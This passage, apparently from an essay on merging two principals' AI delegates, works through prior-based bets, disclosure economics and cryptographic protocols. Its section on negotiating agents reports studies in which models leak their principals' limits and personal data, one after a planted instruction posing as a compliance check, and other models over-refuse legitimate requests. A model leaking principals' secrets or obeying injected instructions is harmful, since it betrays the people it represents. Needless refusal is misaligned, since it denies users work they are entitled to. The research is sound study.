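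Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test for such cases. Everyone must prefer the deal, and there must be a single belief that would give each party a reason to agree if they all held it. The cake bet fails because both parties would prefer it to an even split only if the chance of red and the chance of green each exceeded two thirds, which no single belief allows. The duel and the two tries at the safe fail for the same reason.

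Other agreements pass the test even though the parties' beliefs differ. Suppose Ana and Ben can jointly build a chip factory that costs 30 and returns 100 if the design works, and they share the costs and returns equally. Ana's delegate gives the design a 70% chance of working and values her share at 0.7 × 50 − 15 = 20. Ben's delegate gives it a 40% chance and values his share at 0.4 × 50 − 15 = 5. Both would expect to gain at any shared probability above 30%, so the case for the project doesn't depend on either party being mistaken.

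Founders don't have to adopt this test, and they expect to lose something if they do. It should appeal most to founders who accept Hanson's argument that priors which differ by accident deserve little trust. Alice and Bob might split the cake evenly if they came to think that only chance had made one of them expect red and the other green.

### What happens to the loser

Bets of this kind can ruin one side even when the disagreement looks small. The delegates that watched prototypes of the chip both started out expecting even odds, but Ben's delegate held this view more firmly. Suppose the weights start at 1:1, the joint agent divides 100 units after the trials, and utility is the square root of the amount received.

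Eight successes in ten trials are somewhat more likely under the prior of Ana's delegate, so the weights move to about 1.36:1. The joint agent then gives Ana about 65 units and Ben about 35, less than his outside option of 40. Before the trials, both would have preferred this policy to an even split. After 800 successes in 1,000 trials, the weights are about 14:1 and Ben gets less than 1 unit. By then the delegates hardly disagree about the chip, but Ben has lost almost everything because his delegate started out more confident that the chance of success was near one half.

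*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) reports such a loss in a simple simulation. An agent crosses a frozen lake, represented as a grid with two kinds of goal. One principal wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that it slips on 20% of its moves.

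In the first run, moves always succeeded. The agent set out for goal 2, but each successful move multiplied the weight ratio in the first principal's favour by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight moves the ratio had grown about sixfold, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In the second run, the ice was slippery and the agent slipped on its first move. The first principal had assigned slipping zero probability, so its weight fell to zero, and no later observation could have restored it.

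Desai and his co-authors then used 100 simulated continuations at each point to estimate what the losing principal would expect. In the first run, the loser remained optimistic until the agent turned, and then its expectations dropped sharply. In the second, they collapsed after the first move. The researchers note that parties in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. These two runs in a toy world show that the loser may get no gradual warning, though not how often this would happen. They also show that a founder should never contribute a prior that rules out anything that might happen.

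Critch and Russell set a similar condition, saying that bet-settling contracts may lead to more successful negotiations if the principals are still willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. If two AIs irreversibly hand over all their resources and shut down, neither is left to object if it loses. But Ana and Ben still exist after their delegates merge, and Ben may be able to withhold data from the joint agent, challenge the agreement in court or try to have the agent switched off.

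The founders could limit the stakes in advance, for example by guaranteeing each side at least 40 units whatever the joint agent observes. Ben would then have 40 units after the ten trials instead of 35. Each side would give up some of what it expected to win, but the loser would have less reason to break the agreement.

A principal who still has access to the joint agent's sensors has a different temptation, which is to manipulate their readings. For example, Alice could hang a red lamp over the cake to make it look red. Critch and Russell's model excludes such manipulation because the principals do nothing after the agent starts. The paper lists continued control by the principals as a subject for future work.

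### Putting the priors on record

The theorem also assumes that the principals have common knowledge of each other's beliefs when they create the agent. They must already have discussed their disagreement until neither wants to change its mind on learning what the other thinks. The founders may find it hard to tell when they have reached that point, as in the land survey example.

If the parties only report their priors, one of them can gain by lying. Suppose the starting weights are fixed at 1:1, and Alice claims to be only 30% sure that the cake is red. If it is red, the weights become 0.3 : 0.1, or 3:1, and she still gets all of it. If it is green, they become 0.7 : 0.9, which is close enough to equal for the robot to split the cake. By her real beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Bob expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is worse than an even split. By pretending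 to agree with Bob more than she does, Alice makes sure she gets half the cake even if she turns out to be wrong.

The founders therefore have to verify the priors, and record them before the joint agent observes anything that bears on them. Each recorded prior must supply a probability for anything the joint agent might observe, given what it has done, for as long as the agreement lasts, so a single number for the chip design is not enough. That is a lot to write down, so the founders might keep a frozen copy of each delegate's predictive model and consult it whenever the weights need updating.

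### Joint agents with several sets of beliefs

Economists have also studied robust aggregation, in which a group keeps several probability distributions, or priors, and looks for options that do reasonably well under all of them. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), the group uses only weighted averages of its members' priors. If the members agree on a probability, the group adopts it, and if they disagree, the group considers only probabilities within the range of their views. It judges each option by its lowest expected value under any of these priors.

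For the chip design, the set could run from 40% to 70%. Suppose a factory costs 50 and returns 100 if the design works. At the average of 55%, the factory earns an expected 5, so an averaging agent builds it. At 40% it loses an expected 10, so the cautious agent does not. The cautious agent would split the cake evenly, because the total is then 40 whichever of the two AIs is right. But it would never open the safe, because each guess is worth at most 0.3 under the other AI's prior. Dai's two AIs would have even more reason to refuse to merge into this agent than into the averaging one.

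The founders might accept such caution for decisions where they want the same thing. Danan and colleagues (2016) require a group to follow its members' unanimous preferences only where their tastes over the relevant outcomes agree, so the requirement doesn't cover duels. They let each member, like the group, have a set of priors. As *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) restates their result, each prior in the group's set must then be a weighted sum of priors from the members' sets.

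In *Robust Social Planning*, Mudekereza (2025) considers a planner who worries that all of the members' beliefs may be wrong. He shows that, under a unanimity condition like that of Danan and colleagues, a planner who adds up utilities and wants protection against such errors will adopt one member's belief instead of combining the members' beliefs. Such a planner distrusts averaged beliefs and may regard a 55% chance, obtained by averaging 70% and 40%, as a statistical artefact that no actual model of the chip supports. The February 2026 revision, *Robust Aggregation of Preferences*, keeps this result and presents it as following from several requirements taken together.

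Both founders would rarely accept a joint agent of this kind. In the safe example, the agent might adopt the first AI's belief and try only the first combination, which the second AI expects to fail. The second AI would agree only if it got something else in return.

Mudekereza finds that combining beliefs becomes possible again if the members have different tastes and the ranges of belief they consider plausible overlap. In one version, each range surrounds a best guess, the ranges share exactly one belief, and the planner uses that belief. Suppose Ana's delegate has a best guess of 70% and considers anything from 50% to 90% plausible, while Ben's has a best guess of 40% and considers 30% to 50% plausible. The planner uses 50%, the only probability in both ranges. This is closer to the best guess of Ben's delegate, who has the narrower range, because the planner gives more weight to more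 confident members. But that gives each delegate a reason to claim a narrower range than it has, so the founders would have to check the delegates' confidence as well as their beliefs.

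## Deciding what private information to disclose

Pooling evidence gives a joint agent better predictions, but it also shows each founder things that the other would rather keep private. Ana may be seriously ill, and if Ben knew, he would expect her to draw heavily on shared funds. She may plan to buy the land next to his, her delegate may have a security flaw, or she may be willing to merge for much less than she is asking. The founders have to decide how to handle such facts before they merge, because if the talks fail, Ben will still know whatever he has learned.

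Ana could say nothing, but that protects her only if Ben can't draw conclusions from her silence. He often can if favourable information would have been easy for her to prove.

### How silence becomes bad news

Suppose Ana is bringing a private dataset to the merger. It could be worth anything from 0 to 100 units, with every value equally likely, and only she knows which. She can have an auditor certify the exact value or stay silent, but no auditor will certify a false figure. Economists call this verifiable disclosure, because the receiver can check whatever the sender states. Ben credits Ana with whatever he expects the dataset to be worth. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked out what happens in such cases:

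1. If no owner certified anything, Ben would credit a silent owner with the average, 50.
2. Owners whose datasets are worth more than 50 would then do better to certify them. Only values from 0 to 50 remain among the silent, so Ben lowers the credit for silence to 25.
3. Owners between 25 and 50 now have a reason to certify as well. The credit falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on.
4. In the end everyone certifies except the owner of a worthless dataset, to whom it makes no difference.

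Economists call this process unraveling. If Ana's dataset is worth 40, she would prefer that there were no auditors, because Ben would then credit her with 50. With auditors, she discloses the figure without being asked, because he would otherwise assume the dataset was worth less.

Unraveling can also help a merger. When neither side could prove its outside option, a party with 40 had a reason to claim 55. If a signed offer from a third party can prove an outside option of 55, only a party that has 55 can claim it, and the other side can take silence to mean 40. Every worthwhile merger then happens if both sides are simply asked to report their outside options.

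### What stops the unraveling

Disclosure is rarely free, and *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) studies how its cost affects what people disclose. Suppose the audit costs 10 units. An owner then certifies only if the dataset is worth at least 10 more than the value Ben credits to silent owners. If Ben starts with a credit of 50, owners with datasets worth more than 60 certify, so he lowers the credit to 30. Owners above 40 then certify, and he lowers the credit to 20. The cutoff for certifying keeps falling, to 30, 25 and 22.5, but never below 20. If everyone below 20 stays silent, Ben credits them with 10, and an owner at exactly 20 gets 10 from either staying silent or paying to certify. Owners below 20 therefore keep their exact figures private, though Ben knows the figures are low.

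Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, considered a receiver who isn't sure that the sender has the information at all. Suppose the audit is free again, but there is only an even chance that Ana has ever valued her dataset. A silent owner may know nothing, in which case the dataset is worth 50 on average, or may be hiding a value below Ben's credit for silence, s. The credit has to equal the average over both groups:

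s = (50 + s/100 × s/2) / (1 + s/100),

which gives about 41. If Ana knows that her dataset is worth less than 41, she can hide among the owners who know nothing. Even if there is a 90% chance that she knows, the credit falls only to about 24.

Such doubts protect open agents less. If Ben's delegate can inspect the memory of Ana's delegate, it can check whether a valuation is there. Ana could hide the figure only by keeping it from her own delegate, and Ben might still suspect that she had it.

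She could also avoid finding out. *Does Imperfect Data Privacy Stop People from Collecting Personal Information?* (2017) describes a laboratory experiment on this choice, motivated by health data. In theory, people who must disclose whatever they collect will collect nothing, and people with perfect privacy will collect everything. Participants' behaviour differed between these two settings in the predicted direction, but under imperfect privacy they collected information about as readily as under perfect privacy. A merger that exposes everything its founders know is closer to mandatory disclosure, so it might lead them to learn less beforehand, which would leave the joint agent less informed too.

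Silence also has to have a worst interpretation, which for the dataset is a value of zero. But suppose Ana plans to expand either north or south, and Ben wants to find out which so that he can buy the land first. Ana wants him to believe the opposite of her actual plan. If he assumes one direction when she is silent, she is happy to stay silent when her plan is the other. If he considers both equally likely, she prefers silence whatever her plan is.

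Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990), in *Strategic Information Revelation*, gave conditions under which several parties will all reveal what they know. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, stated the requirement in terms of worst cases. Every vague statement must leave open a possibility that the sender would not want the receiver to believe if any of the others were true. The receiver can then respond to a vague statement by assuming that possibility. Information about quality or strength usually meets this requirement, but information about plans, passwords or weak points often does not.

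### How far people carry the reasoning

Even where unraveling should be complete, it depends on people drawing the right conclusions from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game where a sender can show private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld, unless they played repeatedly and got feedback.

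*Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2015) describes a laboratory labour market in which workers could pay to reveal their productivity. A worker who reveals it can gain, but makes the silent workers look worse, which may lead them to reveal theirs too. This process, called unraveling, was frequent but less common than the theory predicts. Participants followed the theory more often when it predicted concealment than when it predicted disclosure, and workers with low productivity were especially likely to stay silent when the theory predicted they would disclose.

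The researchers find this consistent with level-k reasoning, in which people think only a few steps ahead. The dataset example shows why this would affect low values most. An owner whose dataset is worth 90 sees at once that 90 is more than the 50 she would be credited with for staying silent. An owner whose dataset is worth 15 has a reason to certify only after that credit has fallen from 50 to 25 and then to 12.5. If she expects Ben to stop at 25, she stays silent, which is the right choice if he does stop there.

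Capable delegates would probably not stop at 25. They can calculate where the process ends, and if they can read each other's reasoning, each knows the other has calculated it too. People in these experiments kept some of their privacy because others reasoned imperfectly, and Ana shouldn't count on Ben's delegate to do the same.

### Facts that the other side can use

With the dataset, Ana lost only the benefit of Ben's ignorance. Disclosure can cost her more if he can act on what he learns. Suppose he makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. His own outside option is 40, the merged total is 100, and hers could be anything from 0 to 60, all equally likely. Merging is therefore worthwhile for almost any value, but whether it happens depends on what she can prove:

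- If she can prove nothing, Ben does best to offer 30. She refuses half the time, because her outside option is higher.
- If she proves the exact figure, he offers her just that. They always merge, but she gains nothing from it.
- If she can prove only the range that contains it (0 to 30, 30 to 45, 45 to 52.5 and so on), Ben does best to offer the top of the range. They always merge, and she almost always gains. With an outside option of 35, for example, she gets 45.

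So proving a vague truth can be better for both of them than silence. It is also better for Ana than full disclosure, although Ben would gain most if she proved the exact figure. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies the general case, in which the sender doesn't want the receiver to know everything. It compares this with a setting in which someone designs in advance what the receiver will learn, and finds that voluntary disclosure can lead to virtually the same set of payoffs. The sender may do as well as if she could commit to the best information policy. But in some possible outcomes she is worse off than if she couldn't prove anything, so it isn't clear in advance whether the ability to prove facts will help her.

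*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which disclosure does even more damage. Two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more from an attack on the wrong one, so it doesn't attack while it thinks the two are equally likely. Country 2 can prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also find the weak point.

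Suppose, for example, that the territory is worth 100, fighting destroys 10 units of value for each country, and country 2 has a 70% chance of winning if it is strong and 30% if it is weak. Fighting is then worth 60 to a strong country 2 and 20 to a weak one. If country 1 thinks there is only a 20% chance that country 2 is strong, it does best to offer just over 20. A weak country 2 accepts. A strong one fights, which destroys 20 units in total. It could get an offer of 60 by admitting the inspectors, but if it would then lose 15 to the sneak attack, it is better off fighting.

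Ana would be in the same position if she could prove that her outside option is strong only by giving Ben's delegate access to systems that contain a security hole. The problem would disappear if she could prove this without revealing anything else, which cryptography sometimes makes possible.

### Disclosing on conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose another remedy, for agents that can read each other's code. Each party submits a program that examines the other's program and then decides whether to disclose and how to act. Country 2's program could admit the inspectors only if country 1's program will leave the weak point alone and offer 65 to a strong opponent. Country 2 then gets 65 instead of the 60 it expected from war, and country 1 gets 35 instead of 20. If country 1 submits any other program, country 2 discloses nothing and punishes country 1.

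They prove that such programs can bring about any feasible outcome in which each party, whatever it privately knows, expects at least as much as it could get if the others tried to punish it without disclosing their secrets to it. These outcomes always include some that leave no possible gains unused. This does not contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, in which each party has to prefer honesty to lying about its value. Here a party gains nothing by lying, because the programs cooperate only with parties that verifiably disclose their private information.

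The result shows what is possible and does not predict what agents will do. The same kind of program can keep the parties at a wasteful outcome. If there are several good outcomes, the parties still have to agree on which to aim for, so Ana and Ben would have to bargain over the weights again. The model also assumes that the parties share a prior about each other's private facts, but founders may not.

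Programs that each wait to see what the other does could wait forever. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton's programs disclose and cooperate unconditionally with a small probability, and a shared random signal makes them all do so at the same time. A cheat can gain a little from this, at most about 2 units if the probability is 1% and the highest possible payoff is 100.

A more practical difficulty is that an agent's code may contain the secrets it is supposed to guard. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code for an agent's strategy from its private information. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything another agent refused to disclose. Even then, each agent has to show that the code it shared controls what it does. Neural networks trained by different developers may be unable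 to understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate. The researchers say neither current AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency this scheme needs.

Agents don't always benefit from more insight into each other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites research in which being able to simulate other agents makes cooperation possible when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also leave agents worse off by enabling new threats.

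Parties without such programs can disclose in stages. In *Strategic Information Exchange* (2010), two players each know something valuable to the other, and each rewards the other's disclosures with more of its own. If they are patient enough, they can reach almost any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it would get by acting on its initial knowledge. They share most of the information early, but the exchange never formally ends, so each always has more to learn from the other. Ana and Ben could trade survey results this way. Staged disclosure would not help country 2, because it would be in danger as soon as country 1 learned where its weak point is.

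### Agreements not to ask

The remedies so far help Ana disclose safely, but she may not want to disclose at all. In *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), the law professor Scott Peppet argues that the ability to prove things about oneself threatens privacy even if every disclosure is voluntary. People with clean medical records and impressive credit scores will want to show them in return for better treatment. Others may then have to reveal theirs to avoid suspicion, which makes disclosure less consensual and more coerced. In a post that year on The Health Care Blog, *The Quantified Self Making the Personal Public*, he wondered whether people might one day have to track themselves to prove, for example, that they are good parents. A review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, takes Peppet's argument as a challenge to the older view that the right laws could let people hide embarrassing facts.

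The dataset example supports Peppet's complaint about coercion. When an audit costs 10, four owners in five pay for it, so the average owner ends up with 42. If nobody could certify anything, every owner would get 50, and Ben would be no worse off on average. Owners whose datasets are worth between 20 and 60 choose to certify, yet they still end up with less than 50. Even a free audit makes people who dislike risk worse off, judged before they know what their datasets are worth. If Ana's utility is the square root of the amount she receives, she values the prospect of disclosure at that point only as much as a guaranteed 44.

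Founders can therefore reasonably want a rule that keeps some subjects out of the negotiations. If the rule only stopped Ben from asking, owners with good figures would volunteer them, and he would still draw conclusions about those who didn't. The rule also has to stop people from volunteering the information, or stop the other side from using it. In the United States, for instance, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 limits when health insurers and employers can request or use genetic information.

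The founders also need to adopt such a rule before they know whom it will favour. Once Ana knows that her dataset is worth 90, she has no reason to sign. If only owners with poor figures sign, others will take signing as evidence of poor figures, and the agreement will unravel just as silence did. Otherwise, somebody else has to impose the rule, such as a legislature or the companies that build the delegates.

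A ban can also remove information that a merger needs. If Ana and Ben couldn't prove their outside options, they would again miss some worthwhile mergers. If Ana couldn't describe her dataset, the joint agent might use it badly. A ban makes most sense for facts that would change only how the founders divide the gains, as Ana's illness might. It is harder to defend for facts that determine whether they should merge or what the joint agent should do. A delegate may also be able to infer an illness from spending records, so for some facts the ban would have to cover the clues as well.

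### What AI agents give away

All this assumes that delegates disclose only what they decide to, but language models that negotiate for users often disclose information without getting anything in return. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models in simulated negotiations over things such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand goods. Each model knew the worst terms its principal would accept. The other side followed a script and offered exactly those terms as soon as it learned them.

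The models revealed this limit in 2% to 80% of the negotiations, depending on the model. All but one revealed it more often than they accepted a deal that violated it. In one case, an internet provider offered a credit of $140. The model asked for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint if she got less than $145, and the provider settled at $145.

Liu also measured how much such a remark reduces a negotiator's gains. A simple rule-based program that negotiated carefully obtained 70% of the available gains on average, but none when Liu added one sentence stating its limit. A similar sentence lost two language models about 30% of the available gains in negotiations that ended in agreement with or without it. Real opponents may take less advantage of a stated limit, since current language models often fail to exploit one they know. However, Liu did not count what a model reveals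 through its pattern of concessions.

Some models also disclosed personal data. When a message disguised as an automated compliance check asked for a passport number and home address, one model supplied both. Planted instructions like this increased breaches of the principal's trust by 16 percentage points, more than any other tactic Liu tried. The tests included no commercial frontier models, and the hybrid reasoning models ran with their reasoning turned off, so the results may not reflect what the best delegates can do.

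A delegate that refuses to say anything does not solve the problem. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models, some of them commercial, in conversations where the other party probes for secrets and applies pressure. Nine mostly resisted the pressure while still doing what their principals asked, leaking something in 12% of the conversations and refusing or missing a legitimate request in 14%. Three others leaked in only 3% but failed on legitimate requests in 67%. Li and Shi tried special instructions and extra training, but each reduced one kind of failure only by increasing the other. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents of this kind. When Liu gave Li and Shi's instructions to one model, it breached less often, but the share of negotiations that ended in agreement fell from 59% to 26%.

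A partial leak can do as much harm as a full one, because a capable adversary can work out the rest. *MAGPIE* (2025), a test in which several agents negotiate with one another, therefore counts both kinds of leak. Li and Shi note that the agents leaked a great deal even when they were explicitly told what to keep private.

Agents also collect more information than they need. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined what ten agents looked up, rather than what they disclosed, in 1,182 test cases and found that unnecessary collection of sensitive information was widespread. A delegate that lets another agent inspect it may expose everything it has collected, including information it would never have mentioned. Ana is therefore safer keeping her medical records from her delegate than sharing them and telling it not to disclose them.

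## Cooperating without disclosing

Ana's delegate can't leak a medical record it has never seen, but it needs some private facts, such as her outside option, to judge whether a merger is worthwhile. The two delegates could give these facts to a lawyer whom both principals trust, and the lawyer would tell them only whether to merge and on what terms. Secure computation, a branch of cryptography, lets the delegates compute the same answer themselves without showing their private facts to each other or to a third party.

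### Adding up secret numbers

Suppose Ana and Ben are considering a merger with a third founder, Cara. Their outside options are 4, 7 and 2, and each founder knows only their own. Together they would have 15, so they want to know whether their outside options add up to less than 15. They can use additive secret sharing, counting on a 20-hour clock, where 0 comes after 19.

Each founder splits their number into three shares that add up to it on this clock. Ana picks 11 and 15 at random. Her third share then has to be 18, because 11 + 15 + 18 = 44, which is two full turns of the clock plus 4. She keeps the 11, sends the 15 to Ben and sends the 18 to Cara. The others do the same, and each founder adds up the shares they now hold:

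| | Ana holds | Ben holds | Cara holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of Ana's 4 | 11 | 15 | 18 |
| Shares of Ben's 7 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Shares of Cara's 2 | 8 | 17 | 17 |
| Total on the clock | 2 | 1 | 10 |

The founders announce their totals, which add up to 13. This is the sum of 4, 7 and 2, so a merger would create a surplus of 2.

Ben learns nothing from his share of Ana's number, because that share was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 19 whatever her number was. He and Cara would learn nothing even if they combined their shares of it. But they could subtract their own numbers, 7 and 2, from the sum, 13, and get her 4. No way of computing the sum can prevent this, because the sum and their own numbers are enough to work out hers.

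The founders can keep their numbers private, but they have to trust each other to follow the steps. If Cara announced 15 instead of 10, the sum would come out as 18 and the merger would look like a loss. Multiplying shared numbers takes further rounds of messages, and with addition and multiplication a group can carry out any fixed calculation. Without encryption, however, the inputs stay secret only if fewer than half of the participants collude, which can't be guaranteed with two founders because each one is half the group.

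### Yao's method for two parties

Two founders therefore need encryption. The computer scientist Andrew Yao raised their problem in 1982 with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much money they have. His general method for two parties, now called garbled circuits, works for any fixed calculation. In the simplest case, Ana and Ben will merge on fixed terms if both are willing, and each delegate's secret is a yes or a no:

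1. Ana's delegate makes up four random keys, which stand for a yes from Ana, a no from Ana, a yes from Ben and a no from Ben.
2. There are four possible pairs of answers. For each pair, Ana's delegate writes down the result ("merge" for two yeses and "do not merge" otherwise) and encrypts it so that only the two matching keys together can open it. It shuffles the four encrypted results and sends them to Ben's delegate, along with the key for Ana's actual answer. The key is a random string, so Ben's delegate can't tell which answer it stands for.
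3. Ben's delegate now needs the key for his answer. If it asked openly, it would give the answer away. If it received both of his keys, it could open two results and work out Ana's answer. The delegates therefore use a procedure called oblivious transfer, in which Ben's delegate receives the one key it chooses and learns nothing about the other, while Ana's delegate doesn't learn which key it chose.
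4. Ben's delegate can now open exactly one result, which it reports to Ana's delegate.

For larger calculations, the delegates link many such tables, and opening an entry in one table yields a key for the next.

Ana and Ben don't need an outsider for this. They both rely on the mathematical assumption that nobody can open the encrypted results without the keys. Ben's delegate also has to trust that Ana's delegate filled in the table correctly, since a dishonest table could reveal Ben's answer to Ana. Ana's delegate has to trust Ben's to report the true result. Even if both delegates are honest, Ana learns that Ben said no if she said yes and the result is "do not merge", but she learns nothing about his answer if she said no.

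### Zero-knowledge proofs

Ana's delegate can reassure Ben's about the table with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to Ben, who is colour-blind. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana then says whether he swapped them. If the balls looked the same to her too, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

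Cryptographers can construct similar proofs about data. If a bank has signed a statement of Ana's outside option, her delegate can prove that the signed figure is at least 55 without showing the figure or the statement. Ana relies on the mathematics to keep the rest hidden, and Ben relies on it to prevent false proofs. Ben also has to trust the bank, because the proof doesn't show that the signed figure is accurate.

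Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) describe two further limits in *NDAI Agreements*. First, a buyer learns only about the properties he thinks to ask about. Someone who wants a forklift could receive proof that an item lifts 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, even though the item is an elephant. Second, the proven fact may itself be valuable. During the Second World War, proof that somebody had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programmes, even without details of the method.

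### Secure hardware

Alternatively, the delegates can send their secrets to a sealed area of a processor, known as a trusted execution environment. The chip encrypts this area's memory, so the owner of the machine can't read what happens inside. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) explains how an outsider can check what is running there, a process called remote attestation. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key. It also signs a random number that the outsider just chose, which shows that the reply isn't a copy of an old one.

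Ana and Ben then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and anyone who can get at the machine. SecurityWeek reported that in an attack called TEE.fail, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), the device cost less than $1,000, and the researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including keys that sign attestations, which came from fully updated machines. With a signing key, Ben could run a program that records everything and still pass the check by Ana's delegate. The founders should therefore use a machine neither can physically reach.

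### Replacing a mediator

Cryptographers usually design a protocol to protect an honest party from a malicious one. Ana and Ben will each follow the protocol only if it benefits them, so they fit neither category. In *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000) asked whether such players could use encryption to replace a trusted mediator.

Their example is the game of Chicken. Ana and Ben can each claim a site or yield it. If both yield, they get 4 each. If only one claims it, that one gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both claim it, they get nothing. A mediator could choose with equal probability among three outcomes (both yield, only Ana claims, or only Ben claims) and tell each of them only their own instruction. If Ana hears "claim", she gets 5 by obeying, the most she can get. If she hears "yield", Ben is equally likely to have heard either instruction.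 Yielding then gets her an average of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and claiming gets her (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, so she has no reason to disobey. Each of them expects about 3.3, compared with 3 if they openly tossed a coin for the site. The scheme would fail if Ana knew what Ben had heard, because she would claim the site whenever he was going to yield.

Two delegates can do the mediator's work themselves:

1. Ana's delegate shuffles the three pairs of instructions, encrypts every instruction and sends the list to Ben's.
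2. Ben's delegate picks a pair. It disguises Ana's instruction so that her delegate can still decrypt it but can't tell which pair it came from. It adds a secret random number to Ben's instruction, which this type of encryption allows, and sends both back.
3. Ana's delegate decrypts both. The first is Ana's instruction. The second is Ben's plus a number that only his delegate knows, so it means nothing to Ana's delegate, which returns it. Ben's delegate then subtracts the number.

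Zero-knowledge proofs show that each side followed the steps. If one side cheats or stops early, the other punishes it with the move that leaves it worst off. In this game that move is claiming the site, which limits the cheat's payoff to 1. Dodis and colleagues prove that in a two-player game, players with limited computing power can match the payoffs any such mediator would give them. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) recounts that four or more players can do so without encryption, just by talking. Smaller groups can't do this in general unless they know each other's utilities, according to *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008).

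The punishment may not be credible when it also hurts the punisher. Dodis and colleagues acknowledge this and claim a stronger version of the theorem for most cases of interest. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010) nevertheless finds their original analysis too weak for a game played in stages, and offers a new protocol for a narrower class of mediators.

### Deciding on a merger in secret

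For a full merger, each delegate submits its principal's utility function and outside option as secret inputs. The protocol looks for weights that leave both principals better off than they would be alone, and chooses among them by a rule the founders have agreed on. The protocol outputs only "merge, with these weights" or "do not merge".

A protocol that keeps the agents' private information secret during the calculation may still reveal it through the result. Suppose outside options are the only secrets, the merged total is 100, and the rule divides the surplus equally. Ana's outside option is 40 and Ben's is 48, so the surplus is 12, and she gets 46 while he gets 54. Ana knows the rule and can see that her half of the surplus is 6, so she can work out that Ben's outside option is exactly 100 − 12 − 40 = 48.

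The founders could reveal less by using a cruder rule, under which they merge on equal terms if both outside options are below 50 and otherwise stay separate. If they merge, Ana learns only that Ben's option is below 50. She also has no reason to lie, because a false figure can't improve her terms and could only cause a merger she doesn't want or prevent one she does. But the founders miss some good mergers. In the earlier example, where each side had an outside option of either 40 or 55, this rule allows a merger only when both have 40. The expected surplus is 0.36 × 20 = 7.2, compared with about 9.26 under the best rule that made honesty worthwhile.

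The founders also have to limit how often they run the protocol. If it reported only whether the two outside options add up to less than 100, Ana could find Ben's figure to within 5 by entering 50, then 55, then 60, and so on until the answer changed.

### False inputs and early exits

Secure computation ensures that the result follows from the inputs, but not that the inputs are true. Ana's delegate can report her outside option as 55 when it is 40. Encryption only makes the lie harder to detect, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies.

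The protocol could instead accept only figures that a bank or an auditor has signed. Ana can then no longer lie about a certified fact, so the theorem doesn't apply. If certification is optional, the protocol can treat a missing signature as the worst possible figure. Ana is then under the same pressure to certify as she was to disclose, but Ben learns only what the terms reveal, without seeing the figure or being told whether she certified it. This works for bank balances and signed offers, but nobody can sign Ana's utility function in the same way, and proving what her delegate wants is a harder problem.

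Another difficulty is that one side may see the result first and stop. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties can't fully prevent this. Even if they only want to toss a fair coin by exchanging messages, one of them can always bias the result. Neither can predict the coin at the start, and both know how it landed at the end. Since they send messages one at a time, at some point one knows more than the other. That party can stop when the result looks bad and leave the other to settle on a result alone. More messages can reduce the bias but can't remove it.

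How much harm a delegate can do by stopping early depends on what the protocol decides. If it draws lots for the weights, a delegate that sees it has lost has an incentive to break off and claim the connection failed, which is why the paperclip and staple AIs had to hand over their resources before the draw. If the protocol only computes weights that make both sides better off, a delegate that stops loses its share of the surplus, so it would stop only if what it had learned about the other side was worth more. The parties can also run many rounds of which only one, unknown to them in advance, contains the real result, so a delegate that stops early probably leaves with a fake one. *Rational Secret Sharing Revisited* extends techniques for self-interested parties to any calculation, under certain assumptions about what the parties want.

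### What today's systems can do

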